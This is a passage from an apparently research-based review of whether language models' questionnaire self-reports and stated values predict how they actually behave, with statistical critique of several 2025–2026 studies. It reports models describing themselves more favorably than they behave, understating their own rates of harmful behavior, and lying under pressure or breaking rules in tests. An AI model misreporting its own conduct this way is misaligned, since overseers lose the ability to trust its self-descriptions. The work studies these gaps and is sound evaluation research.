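Changing the temperature and random seed may not give a model a stable character to express in both conversations. To test this, the team gave each model 30 short personas, including a former Olympic discus thrower and a bus driver who dislikes gossipy politicians. The personas did make the self-reports more stable. For instance, the correlation between ratings of intention in the shared and separate conversations rose from 0.53 to 0.67.

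Agreement between questionnaire scores and behavior in separate conversations did not recover. The correlation rose only to 0.09 for sycophancy, stayed about the same for risk-taking and implicit bias, and fell to 0.38 for honesty. The fall for honesty came from three models, where very high correlations dropped to between 0.64 and 0.79. None of the nine models that had lost their agreement regained it.

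One reason may be that the personas have so little to do with the tasks. Knowing that its persona throws the discus doesn't help a model decide how many cards to turn over or whether to change its mind about a moral dilemma. The model can still use the description to answer questions about what others expect of it, so its answers vary with the persona while its behavior doesn't. Han and colleagues' personas described the relevant trait directly and still had little effect on the tasks. But those tasks came with explicit goals, so neither study shows how a persona affects behavior when it is relevant to the task and the prompt leaves the choice open.

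### Priming or a common cause

The team distinguishes two reasons why a model's self-reports and behavior might agree. The first is priming, in which a question that mentions a policy makes the model more likely to follow that policy later in the conversation. The second is a common cause, in which training has shaped both what the model says and what it does, so the two match even when the model can't see its earlier answers. Asking the questions and testing the behavior in separate conversations removes the effect of priming but not the effect of training.

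To estimate which source dominates, they compared how many standard deviations the choice of policy shifted the self-reports and the behavior in a shared conversation.

| Task | Shift in self-report | Shift in behavior | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.92 | 7.50 | 0.12 |
| Risk-taking | 1.61 | 2.86 | 0.56 |
| Honesty | 4.67 | 2.28 | 2.05 |
| Implicit bias | 2.98 | 0.73 | 4.07 |

A low ratio means that the questions changed the behavior more than the answers did, as one would expect from priming. Ranking the four tasks by ratio gives the same order as ranking them by the absolute size of their correlations in separate conversations, though this would happen by chance one time in 24. The correlation for implicit bias is negative, so a high ratio doesn't show that self-reports are accurate.

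The evidence for priming is good, because the team changed what was in the conversation and the behavior changed with it. The evidence for a common cause is more indirect. Because a model's training is the same in all 54 of its runs, it can make two scores vary together only through the two policies. If training has made a model both favor calibrated confidence on the questionnaire and report calibrated confidence by default, its ratings will match its behavior even in separate conversations. Three models seem to have this useful kind of accuracy for honesty, but the system prompt was also the same in both conversations and could have contributed. The team acknowledges that it can't locate a common cause without looking inside the models.

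The design also provides little evidence about differences between models, which matter most to someone choosing one. With only 11 models, most comparisons between them were too imprecise to interpret. Two of the eight pairings of a Big Five trait with a task were significant. Models with higher neuroticism scores took fewer risks, as expected from human evidence, but models with higher openness scores were more biased, the opposite of what was expected.

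### Is the answer about the model itself?

Self-reports could match behavior in separate conversations simply because a model knows how AI systems usually behave. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this by asking each model about its own behavior and about "capable AI agents in general". They used nine behavioral evaluations, covering traits such as sycophancy, lying under pressure and breaking rules during multi-step tasks. The 12 model configurations included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without extra reasoning.

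The model had to predict how often a behavior would occur in each of many situations. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, it predicted for each exam subject how often it would abandon a correct answer under pressure from the user. The correlations are across situations, so they measure how well a model predicts where it is most likely to give in, not whether it gives in more than other models.

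| Information given to the model | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

When models were given only a description of the behavior, their answers had almost no correlation with what they did. These questions were about as specific as the follow-up's, but no policy or earlier answer carried over into the task. Seeing the exact test questions helped, but a model's predictions about AI agents in general were just as informative about its own behavior. The average behavior of the other models predicted a model's behavior better than any of these answers, with a correlation of 0.53. Frontier models predicted AI behavior better than smaller models did, but were no better at predicting how their own behavior differed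 from that of other models.

Part of the mismatch comes from models describing themselves too favorably. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would give in to pressure 0% of the time in every exam subject, so its predictions could not correlate with its behavior across subjects. The models also estimated rates of harmful behavior 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. This understatement often removed the differences between their estimates for different situations, which lowered the correlations.

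General knowledge will predict behavior well when all models behave alike, as when they find the same exam subjects hard. The comparison is more informative where models differ, as in the two evaluations of rule-breaking in multi-step tasks. When shown the test questions, models predicted themselves better than they predicted AI agents in general, with correlations of 0.11 and 0.22 against −0.09 and 0.02. But other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behavior at least as well overall, with correlations of 0.24 and 0.21, so this slight advantage isn't evidence of self-knowledge either.

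Self-reports also match only some of the ordinary habits of AI agents, where the tendency to give flattering answers should matter less. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang et al., 2026) observed 18 models on 86 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip, and classified their behavior on 23 dimensions. One dimension was whether a model asks the user questions before answering, afterward, both or never. When the models were asked how they typically behave, their self-descriptions matched their most common behavior on 51% of the dimensions, compared with 33% for random answers. Unstable behavior probably doesn't explain the mismatches, because a model's habits on one set of tasks remained recognizable on another. Where most models share a habit, a correct answer may again reflect what the model knows about AI systems in general.

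## Stated dispositions compared with advice given to users

Users often ask chatbots for advice, such as whether to confront a colleague or book a flight, but rarely ask them to turn over cards for points. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) describes STAR, a test built from requests for advice like these. Each scenario was generated from the questionnaire item it would be compared with. This matched self-report and behavior more closely than *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), the follow-up to *The Personality Illusion*, which used questions that named the task.

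### From a questionnaire item to a dilemma

The researchers took 260 statements from published questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. They dropped those that can't be turned into advice, such as "I sweat when anxious", and reworded the other 155 as statements about what the model recommends.

One item, for example, is about being future-oriented, which counts against impulsiveness. The reworded version is "I recommend that a person should be future oriented." In the matching scenario, a user has enough savings either to maximize retirement contributions for a few years or to spend a year traveling while still young. Investing fits the statement, so a model that agrees with the statement should tend to recommend investing over traveling.

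The rewording also removes an ambiguity. Suppose a user asks whether to help a friend study or get some sleep before an exam. A model that "puts itself in other people's shoes" could side with the friend or with the tired user. Under the reworded statement, that people should put themselves in others' shoes, the matching advice is to help the friend.

Gemini 3 wrote the scenarios, and three people checked each one. A scenario was kept only if all three agreed that it posed a real dilemma and that one action was evidence for the statement and the other was evidence against it. The checkers rejected about 8% of the original scenarios, leaving 2,262, or about 15 per statement. They also rejected 87% of 100 scenarios that the researchers had mixed in with the wrong statements attached, which suggests they read carefully. For each remaining scenario, ten people from a pool of 550 then chose the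 better action.

The 25 models ranged from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro down to a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters. Each model answered every scenario 20 times in free text, and an LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, identified which action each reply recommended. The researchers reviewed 100 of these classifications and found no errors. This task is easier than most LLM judging because it only requires identifying a recommendation, not rating a trait. A model's behavior score is the share of its replies that recommend the action showing the trait.

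### What the models claimed and what they recommended

For the self-report, the models rated their agreement with the same reworded statements on a scale from 1 to 7. The main comparison uses only scenarios in which fewer than 70% of people agreed on the better action. A model may give a clearly right answer regardless of its own tendency, so Taubenfeld and colleagues expected contested scenarios to reveal more about that tendency.

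All 25 models rated themselves below 4, the midpoint, on impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. One of the paper's examples shows what such advice looks like. A user has five minutes to book a discounted trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Grok 4 said to book it, while all the human raters preferred to wait. (Because people agreed, this scenario was not part of the main comparison.)

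Within each trait, the models that rated themselves higher were also often not the ones whose advice showed more of the trait. Across the four traits, average self-ratings ran from about 2 to 6.5, while the share of advice showing the trait ran only from about 40% to 75%. Adding the scenarios on which people agreed further weakened the relationship between self-ratings and advice.

The researchers also tested whether, within each model, advice matched most closely the statements the model endorsed most strongly. This relationship was inconsistent too, and for several traits it was negative. They treat the negative slopes as a sign that self-report predicts little, not as a stable reversal.

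This second comparison has a weakness, because each statement comes with its own scenarios. The researchers asked Gemini 3 to make some scenarios favor the statement, some favor its opposite and some balanced. If a statement's scenarios happen to make the opposing action look wiser, a model will recommend that action however strongly it agrees with the statement. Subtracting people's choices in the same scenarios would help correct for this.

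The paper concludes that self-reports "lack the predictive power necessary to forecast concrete behavioral outcomes". In a summary for Google Research under the same title, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry (2026) mention only "potential limitations". The milder wording fits the evidence better, since the paper presents the comparison in scatterplots without correlation coefficients. With 25 models, a true correlation of 0.3, which would be ordinary in people, could easily produce an observed correlation from −0.1 to 0.6. At the lower end of that range, a scatterplot would seem to show no relationship.

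### Errors of level and errors of rank

In the impulsiveness result, the models' advice seems more impulsive than their self-ratings suggest, which is an error of level. An error of rank puts the models in the wrong order, and only this kind of error lowers a correlation. The table shows four invented models. The third column converts each self-rating to a percentage, with 1 as 0% and 7 as 100%.

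| Model (invented) | Self-rated impulsiveness | As a percentage | Impulsive advice: wrong level, right order | Impulsive advice: right level, wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 17% | 55% | 25% |
| B | 2.5 | 25% | 58% | 42% |
| C | 3.0 | 33% | 61% | 17% |
| D | 3.5 | 42% | 66% | 33% |
| Average | 2.75 | 29% | 60% | 29% |
| Rank correlation with self-rating | | | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Self-reports can correlate perfectly with the advice models give even if every model's advice is far more impulsive than it claims. Someone who wants the most cautious of the four models could then still rely on the questionnaire. If the self-reports instead match the advice on average but rank the models in the wrong order, the questionnaire is accurate about the group but useless for choosing a model.

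Errors of level are also harder to establish because the two scales must be comparable. A rating of 4 and a share of 50% are both midpoints, but that doesn't make them equivalent. If the researchers had written more scenarios in which quick action is wise, every model's share would have risen. Human raters chose the impulsive action about 42% of the time across all scenarios. They were divided by design in the contested ones, so a model at 55% may be no more impulsive than they were. The raters did not rate the statements, and many of them might also endorse thinking before acting and still tell someone to take the year off. Rankings avoid this problem because all the models face the same scenarios.

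The prompt may have widened the gap on impulsiveness. It limited replies to two sentences and required the model to recommend exactly one of the two actions. Without that rule, most models tended to say that both options were possible, which the judge can't score. But telling a user to take some time before deciding is itself cautious, so the rule removed one of the main ways a model could show that it thinks before acting. If some models hedge more than others, the rule could also have changed their ranking.

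### Sexism, racism and morality

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) compared questionnaire answers with behavior by topic instead of item by item. They gave 17 models an established questionnaire on each of three topics, then a task like one a user might request.

| Topic | What the questionnaire asks about | Task | Behavior score |
|---|---|---|---|
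| Sexism | Whether women are "too easily offended", for example | Write reference letters for 24 women and 24 men | How far word choice follows gender stereotypes; 1 means no difference |
| Racism | Whether Black people would do as well as white people if they tried harder | Recommend neighborhoods to users who say they are white or Black | How much better off the neighborhoods recommended to white users are; 0 means no difference |
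| Morality | How much values such as care, fairness, authority and purity matter | Advise on everyday dilemmas | Share of advice that follows the value |

Scores on the questionnaires correlated with one another as they do in people. Sexism and racism scores correlated at 0.47 or 0.53, depending on the version of the paper. Respect for authority correlated with benevolent sexism (the flattering but patronizing kind) at 0.43. Fairness correlated with hostile sexism at −0.28 or −0.37.

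Jung and colleagues count this as convergent validity, but in Campbell and Fiske's terms these are correlations between different traits measured by the same method. A model trained to reject offensive statements will score low on both sexism and racism, however it behaves elsewhere. The sample is also only 17 models, so a correlation has to reach about 0.48 for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

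The comparison with behavior covers 16 models and excludes one that did not follow the task instructions well enough. The rank correlations between questionnaire scores and behavior were weakly positive at best. For sexism and racism they were negative, strongly so in at least one case, so the models with the most biased output tended to have the least biased questionnaire scores. A uniform shift in questionnaire scores could not explain this, because it would leave the models' ranking unchanged.

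Noise can't explain a strong negative correlation. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women or Black people trigger guardrails that a request for a reference letter does not. If so, training could lower a model's questionnaire score without changing the letters it writes.

Differences in model size may also explain some of the negative correlation, at least for racism. Within model families, larger models tended to score lower on the questionnaire but show a larger racial gap in their housing advice. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the gap was 0.86 in the 7-billion-parameter model, 1.83 and 2.66 in the next two sizes, and 3.21 in the 72-billion-parameter model. The scale adds up seven standardized indicators, such as income and poverty, so 3.21 averages nearly half a standard deviation per indicator. A model has to know something about neighborhoods to steer users by race, so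 the gap of only 0.01 in Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, may reflect ignorance more than fairness. Its questionnaire score is also unreliable, because it changed every answer when the researchers reversed the order of the options.

### When models hardly differ

A rank correlation gives a tiny difference between two neighboring models the same weight as a large one. Eight of the 16 models scored between 1.62 and 1.69 on sexism in the letters. Repeated runs of a single model typically varied by more than that, so the order of these eight is close to arbitrary.

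Jung and colleagues averaged five runs of each model, which makes the scores steadier. The reliability of those averages can be estimated from the published means and standard deviations as

reliability = 1 − (variance between runs / 5) / variance between models' averages

| Behavior | Range across models | Typical standard deviation between runs | Estimated reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism in reference letters | 1.42–1.75 | 0.08 | 0.83 |
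| Racial gap in housing advice | 0.01–3.21 | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| Purity in moral advice | 0.39–0.57 | 0.04 | 0.81 |

Even for sexism, where reliability was 0.83, noise between runs would shrink a correlation by only about 9% (√0.83 ≈ 0.91), so the narrow range does little to explain the result. But this estimate covers only repetitions of the same prompts. Every letter was about a woman called Kelly or a man called Joseph, and other names or occupations might have put the models in a different order. Noise can also be a bigger problem in other studies. Contreras found reliabilities of 0.31 to 0.62 for the behavior of 25 models, which limits any correlation with self-report to a maximum of about 0.55 to 0.78.

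In STAR, Taubenfeld and colleagues took one reply per scenario from each of ten leading models and measured how many recommended the same action. Average agreement never fell below 83%, even where people were divided, so the questionnaire had less variation to predict than the human disagreement would suggest. The models still differed noticeably in how often they favored each trait overall, so the questionnaire could be tested on whether it ranked them correctly.

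### Advising and acting

Telling a user to book a trip is different from booking one, but this difference doesn't explain the mismatch in STAR, because the reworded statements are also about advice. Giving advice is a large part of what a chatbot does, and users may act on it. The difference does limit how far the results extend. A model that encourages users to take chances might still be careful when it handles their files, and its ratings of "I recommend" statements are weak evidence of whether the original items would predict that care.

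The reference letters partly answer the objection, since a model that writes a letter is doing the task itself. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) also went beyond advice, comparing the values models stated with the dialogue they wrote in 4,941 scenarios. The two were consistently misaligned, even when the models reasoned explicitly about their values. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue reduced the mismatch more reliably than intervening in the reasoning. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) used 14,784 actions, each tied to a value, a culture and a social topic. It found substantial gaps between stated values and actions in six models, and the size of the gap varied with all three factors. These gaps are a reason not to assume that a model acts on its stated values, but they don't show whether the models that endorse a value most strongly also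 act on it most.

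## A questionnaire written for language models, tested on 25 of them

Most of the studies so far borrowed their traits from psychology. A questionnaire could fail to predict a model's behavior because words for people, such as "talkative" and "anxious", don't fit a chatbot. In *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier work for giving models Big Five questionnaires without questioning the assumptions behind them. If the words are the problem, questions about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for, should predict behavior better.

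Contreras tested this idea by writing a new questionnaire for language models, giving it to 25 of them, and comparing their answers with ratings of what they wrote. The models had no assigned personas, so each respondent was a different default model rather than a different prompt. The self-reports still hardly matched people's ratings, with an average correlation of 0.09.

A second advantage of new questions is that models can't have memorized them. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) examined 21 models and found strong evidence that they had memorized the items of the Big Five Inventory and could adjust their answers to reach a target score.

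### Three hundred items about model behavior

Contreras began with twelve kinds of behavior that research on AI safety and evaluation had found to vary between models, including excessive agreement with users, over-refusal and hedging. Each kind had 20 statements for the model to rate from 1 to 5, about half of them worded in reverse. The statements described observable habits rather than feelings. Another 60 items each described a situation and offered four possible responses.

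The 25 models came from 17 developers and were available in early 2026. They included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model answered every item 30 times in separate conversations, for about 225,000 answers in all.

Contreras used factor analysis to find groups of statements whose ratings rose and fell together across models. The five resulting groups replaced the twelve starting categories, and Contreras kept the 100 of the 240 statements that clearly belonged to a single group. Contreras then named the groups based on what their statements seemed to have in common.

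| Trait | Example of a statement | Answer that raises the score | Statements | Internal consistency | Stability across runs | Match between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Treats each interaction as a single question and answer | Disagree | 29 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Deference | Suggests a better way to reach the user's goal, unasked | Disagree | 26 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
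| Guardedness | Would rather refuse too much than too little | Agree | 16 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Boldness | Takes creative risks when a conventional answer is available | Agree | 10 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Verbosity | Gives more background than the user asked for | Agree | 19 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

Internal consistency is a reliability estimate based on how closely the answers to a scale's statements agree. Stability is the correlation between models' scores in their first 15 runs and their last 15. The last column compares the factor analyses of the two halves, using a coefficient that is 1 when every statement belongs to the same trait to the same degree in both halves. Researchers usually treat values above 0.95 as a full replication.

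These figures are excellent, but both halves come from the same 25 models. They show that the models would give the same answers again (reliability, in Campbell and Fiske's sense), but not that the five traits would appear in other models. Contreras also repeated the analysis 17 times, leaving out one developer each time. At least 90% of the statements stayed with their trait every time, but some traits changed considerably. The match with the full analysis fell to 0.61 for verbosity when OpenAI's four models were left out, to 0.81 for guardedness without Anthropic's three, and to 0.84 for boldness without Google's three.

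The five traits also leave much of the pattern in the answers unexplained. Contreras's planned rule for choosing the number of traits suggested 19, but most were small and hard to interpret, so Contreras compared several solutions and settled on five. A confirmatory factor analysis then tested how well five traits could reproduce the correlations among the 100 statements if each statement reflected only one trait. The comparative fit index was 0.53, on a scale where 0 is no better than assuming that all the statements are unrelated and 1 is the best possible score. The study plan required more than 0.90. Allowing statements to reflect several traits raised the index only to 0.65. A different index, which measures error per degree of freedom, met its planned threshold. Contreras therefore bases the claim of replication on the match between halves and not on overall fit.

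### Rating what the models wrote

To sample behavior, Contreras wrote 20 prompts in the style of ordinary chat messages, four for each trait. In one, a user wants to boil an expensive dry-aged steak for 20 minutes and asks for thoughts, which gives a deferential model a chance to go along with a bad idea. In another, a user is writing a thriller and wants realistic detail about getting a fake driver's license. In a prompt for verbosity, the user just asks for the difference between a crocodile and an alligator. Each model answered each prompt five times, giving 2,500 responses.

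A group of 151 people recruited online rated 300 of these responses, and at least two people rated nearly every one. They rated each response on five statements, one per trait, such as "The AI held back from fully engaging with what was asked" for guardedness. Three LLM judges used the same statements to rate all 2,500 responses, except that no judge rated responses from its own developer's models. A program also counted features of the text, including words, exclamation marks and disclaimers.

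For each trait, the table shows the correlations between self-reports, people's ratings and the judges' ratings across the 25 models. The reliability column estimates how reproducible a model's average human rating would be with a different set of human ratings. The last column corrects the correlation between self-reports and people's ratings for noise in both measures.

| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges | Reliability of people's ratings | Self-report and people, corrected |
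|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Deference | −0.10 | near 0 | 0.25 | 0.31 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | near 0 | 0.63 | 0.62 | −0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | near 0 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | near 0 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 | – | – |

People and judges agreed moderately well about how the models behaved, at 0.51 on average, so the models did differ in ways a questionnaire could predict, except perhaps on deference. The self-reports predicted almost none of these differences. Their average correlation with people's ratings has a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. This interval is below the average correlation between humans' self-ratings and observers' ratings of them (0.35), but it includes the figure for observers who are strangers (0.13). Strangers are the fairer comparison because the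 raters had read only one or two responses from most models.

Noise in the human ratings can't rescue guardedness. The self-reports were so stable that the correction comes almost entirely from the human side:

−0.14 / √0.62 ≈ −0.18

People's ratings of guardedness were the most reliable of the five and agreed best with the judges' ratings, but the corrected correlation between self-reported and rated guardedness is still slightly negative. If self-reported guardedness predicted much about how cautiously models behave across these prompts, this correlation should have been positive.

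The same calculation gives a very different result for verbosity:

0.40 / √0.31 ≈ 0.72

(The paper gives 0.71, from unrounded figures.) A correlation this high would be strong agreement, about level with the corrected figures for people, but it is uncertain. With 25 models, the uncorrected correlation of 0.40 has a margin of error of about 0.4 either way, so it could be close to zero, and the correction enlarges that margin along with the correlation.

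The verbosity result also depends heavily on one model, GPT-5.4 Nano. It rated its own verbosity 3.7 standard deviations below the average, and people rated it the least verbose of the 25. The paper's table of scores for each model gives a correlation of 0.35 for verbosity, a little below the headline figure. Without GPT-5.4 Nano, the correlation falls to 0.11. Contreras reports a similar drop, to as low as 0.20, when leaving out one developer at a time. GPT-5.4 Nano may well have described itself accurately, but that is weak evidence that the scale works for the other 24 models.

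### Self-reports and word counts

People might judge verbosity by their own standard, so the text measures are a useful check. Self-reported verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words a model wrote, 0.26 with its number of disclaimers, and 0.35 with its offers of further help, such as "let me know". Self-reported guardedness correlated with word count more strongly, at 0.46. With 30 pairings of traits and text measures, one or two would appear significant by chance, so this may not mean that guarded models write more, but it is still a poor result for a verbosity scale.

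The judges' ratings of verbosity correlated more strongly with word count (0.87) than people's ratings did (0.44). The rating statement asks whether a response gave more than the user asked for, and the judges treated this as nearly the same thing as being long. A person may think that a long answer to a hard question contains nothing extra, which is closer to what the statement asks.

The other text measures were less useful. The count of refusal phrases correlated at 0.39 with self-reported guardedness but at −0.42 with people's ratings of guardedness. The prompts invited degrees of caution rather than outright refusals, and phrases such as "consult a doctor" apparently often came with helpful answers. Contreras therefore disregards the refusal count.

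### The matrix for the new traits

The next table gives correlations between different traits, calculated from the published scores for each model. Correlations for people's ratings are above the diagonal, and those for self-reports are below it. The italic diagonal repeats the paper's correlations between self-reports and people's ratings of the same trait. The figures for people's ratings are approximate because the scores in the paper's table reproduce its published correlations only to within about 0.07.

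| | Responsiveness | Deference | Guardedness | Boldness | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | *0.18* | 0.05 | −0.75 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Deference | 0.43 | *−0.10* | −0.22 | 0.09 | −0.24 |
| Guardedness | −0.28 | −0.64 | *−0.14* | −0.47 | −0.32 |
| Boldness | −0.63 | −0.28 | 0.21 | *0.10* | 0.44 |
| Verbosity | −0.24 | −0.20 | 0.09 | 0.16 | *0.40* |

All four of Campbell and Fiske's requirements can be checked, though 25 models are too few to settle close comparisons. No trait clearly meets the first, because no trait's correlation between the two methods differs reliably from zero. Only verbosity clearly meets the second. Its correlation between methods is 0.40, while its correlations with other traits across methods are no larger than about 0.23. It narrowly fails the third, which compares that 0.40 with its correlations with other traits measured by the same method, because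 people's ratings of verbosity correlate at 0.44 with their ratings of both responsiveness and boldness. The other four traits fail the third requirement by a wide margin.

The last requirement, that the traits relate to one another in the same way whatever the method, fails most clearly. Responsiveness and boldness correlate at 0.49 in people's ratings of the models but at −0.63 in the models' self-reports. Only five of the ten pairs of traits have correlations with the same sign under both methods. The two sets of correlations correlate with each other at about −0.1, compared with 0.84 in Campbell and Fiske's data on students.

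People's ratings also have problems with discriminant validity. The correlation of −0.75 between responsiveness and guardedness suggests that raters saw the two almost as opposites. This is partly reasonable, because a response that holds back will often be generic too. But such a strong correlation makes it hard for a questionnaire to measure guardedness separately from unhelpfulness.

### What the scales may be measuring

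A tendency to agree with any statement could explain the self-report correlations more simply. According to the paper's scoring key, disagreeing raises the score on all 55 statements in the responsiveness and deference scales, while agreeing raises it on all 45 in the other three. A model that tends to agree with whatever it reads would therefore score low on the first two traits and high on the others. This bias would make responsiveness and deference correlate positively with each other and negatively with the other three traits, which would correlate positively among themselves. All ten observed correlations have these signs.

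Reverse-worded statements can cancel such a bias only if a scale combines them with ordinarily worded ones. Contreras wrote plenty of reverse-worded statements, but none of the final scales contains both kinds. The paper's check for response bias found only small differences, but it grouped statements by their relation to the original twelve categories, not by whether agreeing raised the final score.

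The responsiveness measure includes some statements that a user would see as describing opposite habits. A model scores lower if it agrees that it treats user instructions as a starting point, not a fixed specification, and also if it agrees that it follows the user's approach even when it thinks another would work better. Models that endorse both may be agreeing with statements in general, or may think that each is true in some situations.

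The comparison with the Big Five suggests the same thing. Contreras gave the models the 44-item Big Five Inventory and correlated its five traits with the five new ones. The reverse-keyed extraversion items, for which agreement indicates low extraversion, were so inconsistent with the others that the full scale had a reliability of 0.17. Using only the items for which agreement indicates high extraversion raised this to 0.93. Scored this way, extraversion correlated at 0.53 with boldness and −0.47 with responsiveness. If a general readiness to agree affects all three scores, we would expect the otherwise odd result that more responsive models call themselves less extraverted.

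Contreras instead takes the comparison as a sign that the new traits are distinct from the Big Five, because the largest of the 25 correlations is 0.53 and none remains significant after correction for the number of tests. The low correlations would be good evidence of discriminant validity if the new scales had also shown convergent validity. Without it, the correlations are equally compatible with scales that measure no trait well.

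Contreras concludes that the mismatch between self-report and behavior can't come from borrowed human vocabulary, because the new questionnaire doesn't borrow any. The study does show that writing statements about model behavior wasn't enough to make the two agree. But it doesn't fully rule out that the questionnaire and the human ratings covered different things, because people rated each trait using a single sentence based on its name, while the scales contain much else. For deference, they rated whether the response deferred to the user instead of offering its own judgment, whereas the deference scale includes statements about matching the length of an answer to the question, using headings, and expressing enthusiasm. A model could describe all of these habits correctly and still get a deference score unrelated to the ratings.

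The verbosity scale also mixes different habits. It covers adding extra background and disclaimers, but also softening criticism and dwelling on risks, which don't obviously make an answer longer. A scale limited to unrequested information would be a fairer test of whether models can report how much they write.

### The same behaviors in another format

The 60 multiple-choice items are a second form of self-report. If the models' ratings of general statements reflected a stable view of their own behavior, their choices in specific situations should rank the 25 models in a similar order. Contreras compared the two formats on matching categories of behavior and found an average correlation of −0.067, which is effectively zero.

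The two Big Five questionnaires that Serapio-García and colleagues gave GPT-4o correlated at 0.90, but they shared a format and a set of biographies. Here both formats covered behavior relevant to models and used no human trait words, yet switching from rating statements to choosing responses removed all agreement on average. Zhang and colleagues' personas were more consistent across the same two formats, but they had a written description to follow, which a default model lacks.

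The comparison is less damaging than it seems for two reasons. First, each category had only five scenarios on average, and a model's choice in one scenario depends on the details of that scenario as well as on the model's general tendency. Second, the ratings were scored by the twelve original categories, many of which the factor analysis had broken up. The final deference scale alone contains statements from ten of them. If a category doesn't form a coherent trait in the ratings, its score doesn't measure anything clear that the models' choices could match.

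Even so, the result makes it hard to discuss a model's self-report without naming the format. Contreras acknowledges that a rating scale might put a model into a survey-taking mode that differs from how it acts in a chat. The low correlations with behavior would then reflect a general inconsistency between formats, not a specific failure of models to describe themselves. Under either explanation the questionnaire predicts behavior poorly, but the two suggest different remedies. Inconsistency between formats might shrink if the questions looked more like ordinary requests.

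### Why judges agreed with the models about responsiveness

Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the LLM judges' ratings but at 0.18 with people's ratings. A researcher who checked the questionnaire only against LLM judges would probably conclude that this scale works. The judges' and people's ratings correlated with each other at 0.59, so the gap is not simply due to the two groups seeing different things.

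These three correlations are difficult to explain if all three scores measure one trait and have nothing else in common. Let s, h and j stand for how strongly the self-reports, the human ratings and the judges' ratings depend on the trait. If each score's remaining variance is its own, the correlations are

- self-report and people: s × h
- self-report and judges: s × j
- people and judges: h × j

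Multiplying the last two gives s × h × j². Since j² can't exceed 1, this product can't exceed s × h, the correlation between self-reports and people's ratings. So that correlation should be at least 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31, but it was only 0.18. Random error in the ratings doesn't explain the shortfall because the formulas already allow for it.

With only 25 models, however, the three correlations are too uncertain for the shortfall to mean much. Contreras estimates it at 0.14, but the confidence interval runs from a shortfall of 0.36 to a surplus of 0.07, so the data are still compatible with a single trait. In a more direct test, the self-reports correlated more strongly with the judges than with people (p = 0.042), but this difference would not be significant after correction for testing five traits.

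Earlier versions of the paper reported a correlation of 0.04 between self-reported responsiveness and people's ratings, and rejected the hypothesis of a single trait at p = 0.007. Contreras later found that the scoring had reversed some statements to fit the original twelve categories but had not realigned them with the five new traits, so each score averaged answers scored in opposite directions. After the error was corrected, the overall conclusion still held, but the evidence against a single trait was only suggestive.

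Contreras suspects that the pattern, if real, comes from post-training, the stage in which developers train a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. This training may have given the models and the judges a similar idea of "what a helpful assistant sounds like". A model would then describe itself by that standard, and a judge would rate responses that met it highly, whether or not people found them responsive. The paper therefore presents the questionnaire as a tool for studying how training shapes self-description rather than for predicting behavior.

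Response length, formatting and exclamation marks don't explain the agreement between self-reports and judges. When Contreras held them constant, the correlation rose from 0.53 to 0.67. Whatever the two share must be subtler, such as tone or the kind of content the judges reward. The study did not test either directly.

People and judges could also agree partly because both rated answers to the same 20 prompts, while the questionnaire asked about habits in general. A model that happened to handle a few of those prompts badly would get low ratings from both, which would inflate the correlation of 0.59 between them and make the minimum of 0.31 too high. The self-reports could then agree better with the judges because the judges measured the general trait better, having rated about 100 responses from each model, whereas people rated between 7 and 19. This would explain the results without a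 bias shared by models and judges, but the judges' ratings would have to depend on the trait about three times as strongly as people's ratings do (0.53 / 0.18).

To separate these explanations, people would need to rate many more responses, ideally to prompts that the judges hadn't rated. If people's ratings still correlated with the self-reports at about 0.18 and the judges' ratings at about 0.53, a standard shared by models and judges would become the better explanation. Testing more models would only narrow the margin of error.

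### Related models and twenty prompts

The 25 models provide fewer than 25 independent data points because some are closely related. Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 come from one developer and share much of their training, as do the different sizes of GPT-5.4. This shared background is likely to make related models both describe themselves and behave in similar ways. The three Claude models, for example, have the lowest or nearly the lowest self-reported guardedness and are among the highest on responsiveness and deference, so they contribute heavily to the correlations among those three traits. Contreras estimates that a study would need about 50 models to have an 80% chance of confirming a true correlation of 0.40, the size observed for verbosity.

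With only twenty prompts, some traits also had few chances to appear. For example, a model's answer to a question about crocodiles doesn't show whether the model is guarded. When Contreras looked only at the four prompts meant to bring out caution, the correlation between self-reported guardedness and people's ratings rose from −0.14 to 0.35, and it was positive on all four. We would expect this if models can report their caution but most of the prompts didn't bring it out. However, each model had only about seven relevant ratings, the confidence interval still includes zero, and the result is not significant after correction for testing five traits.

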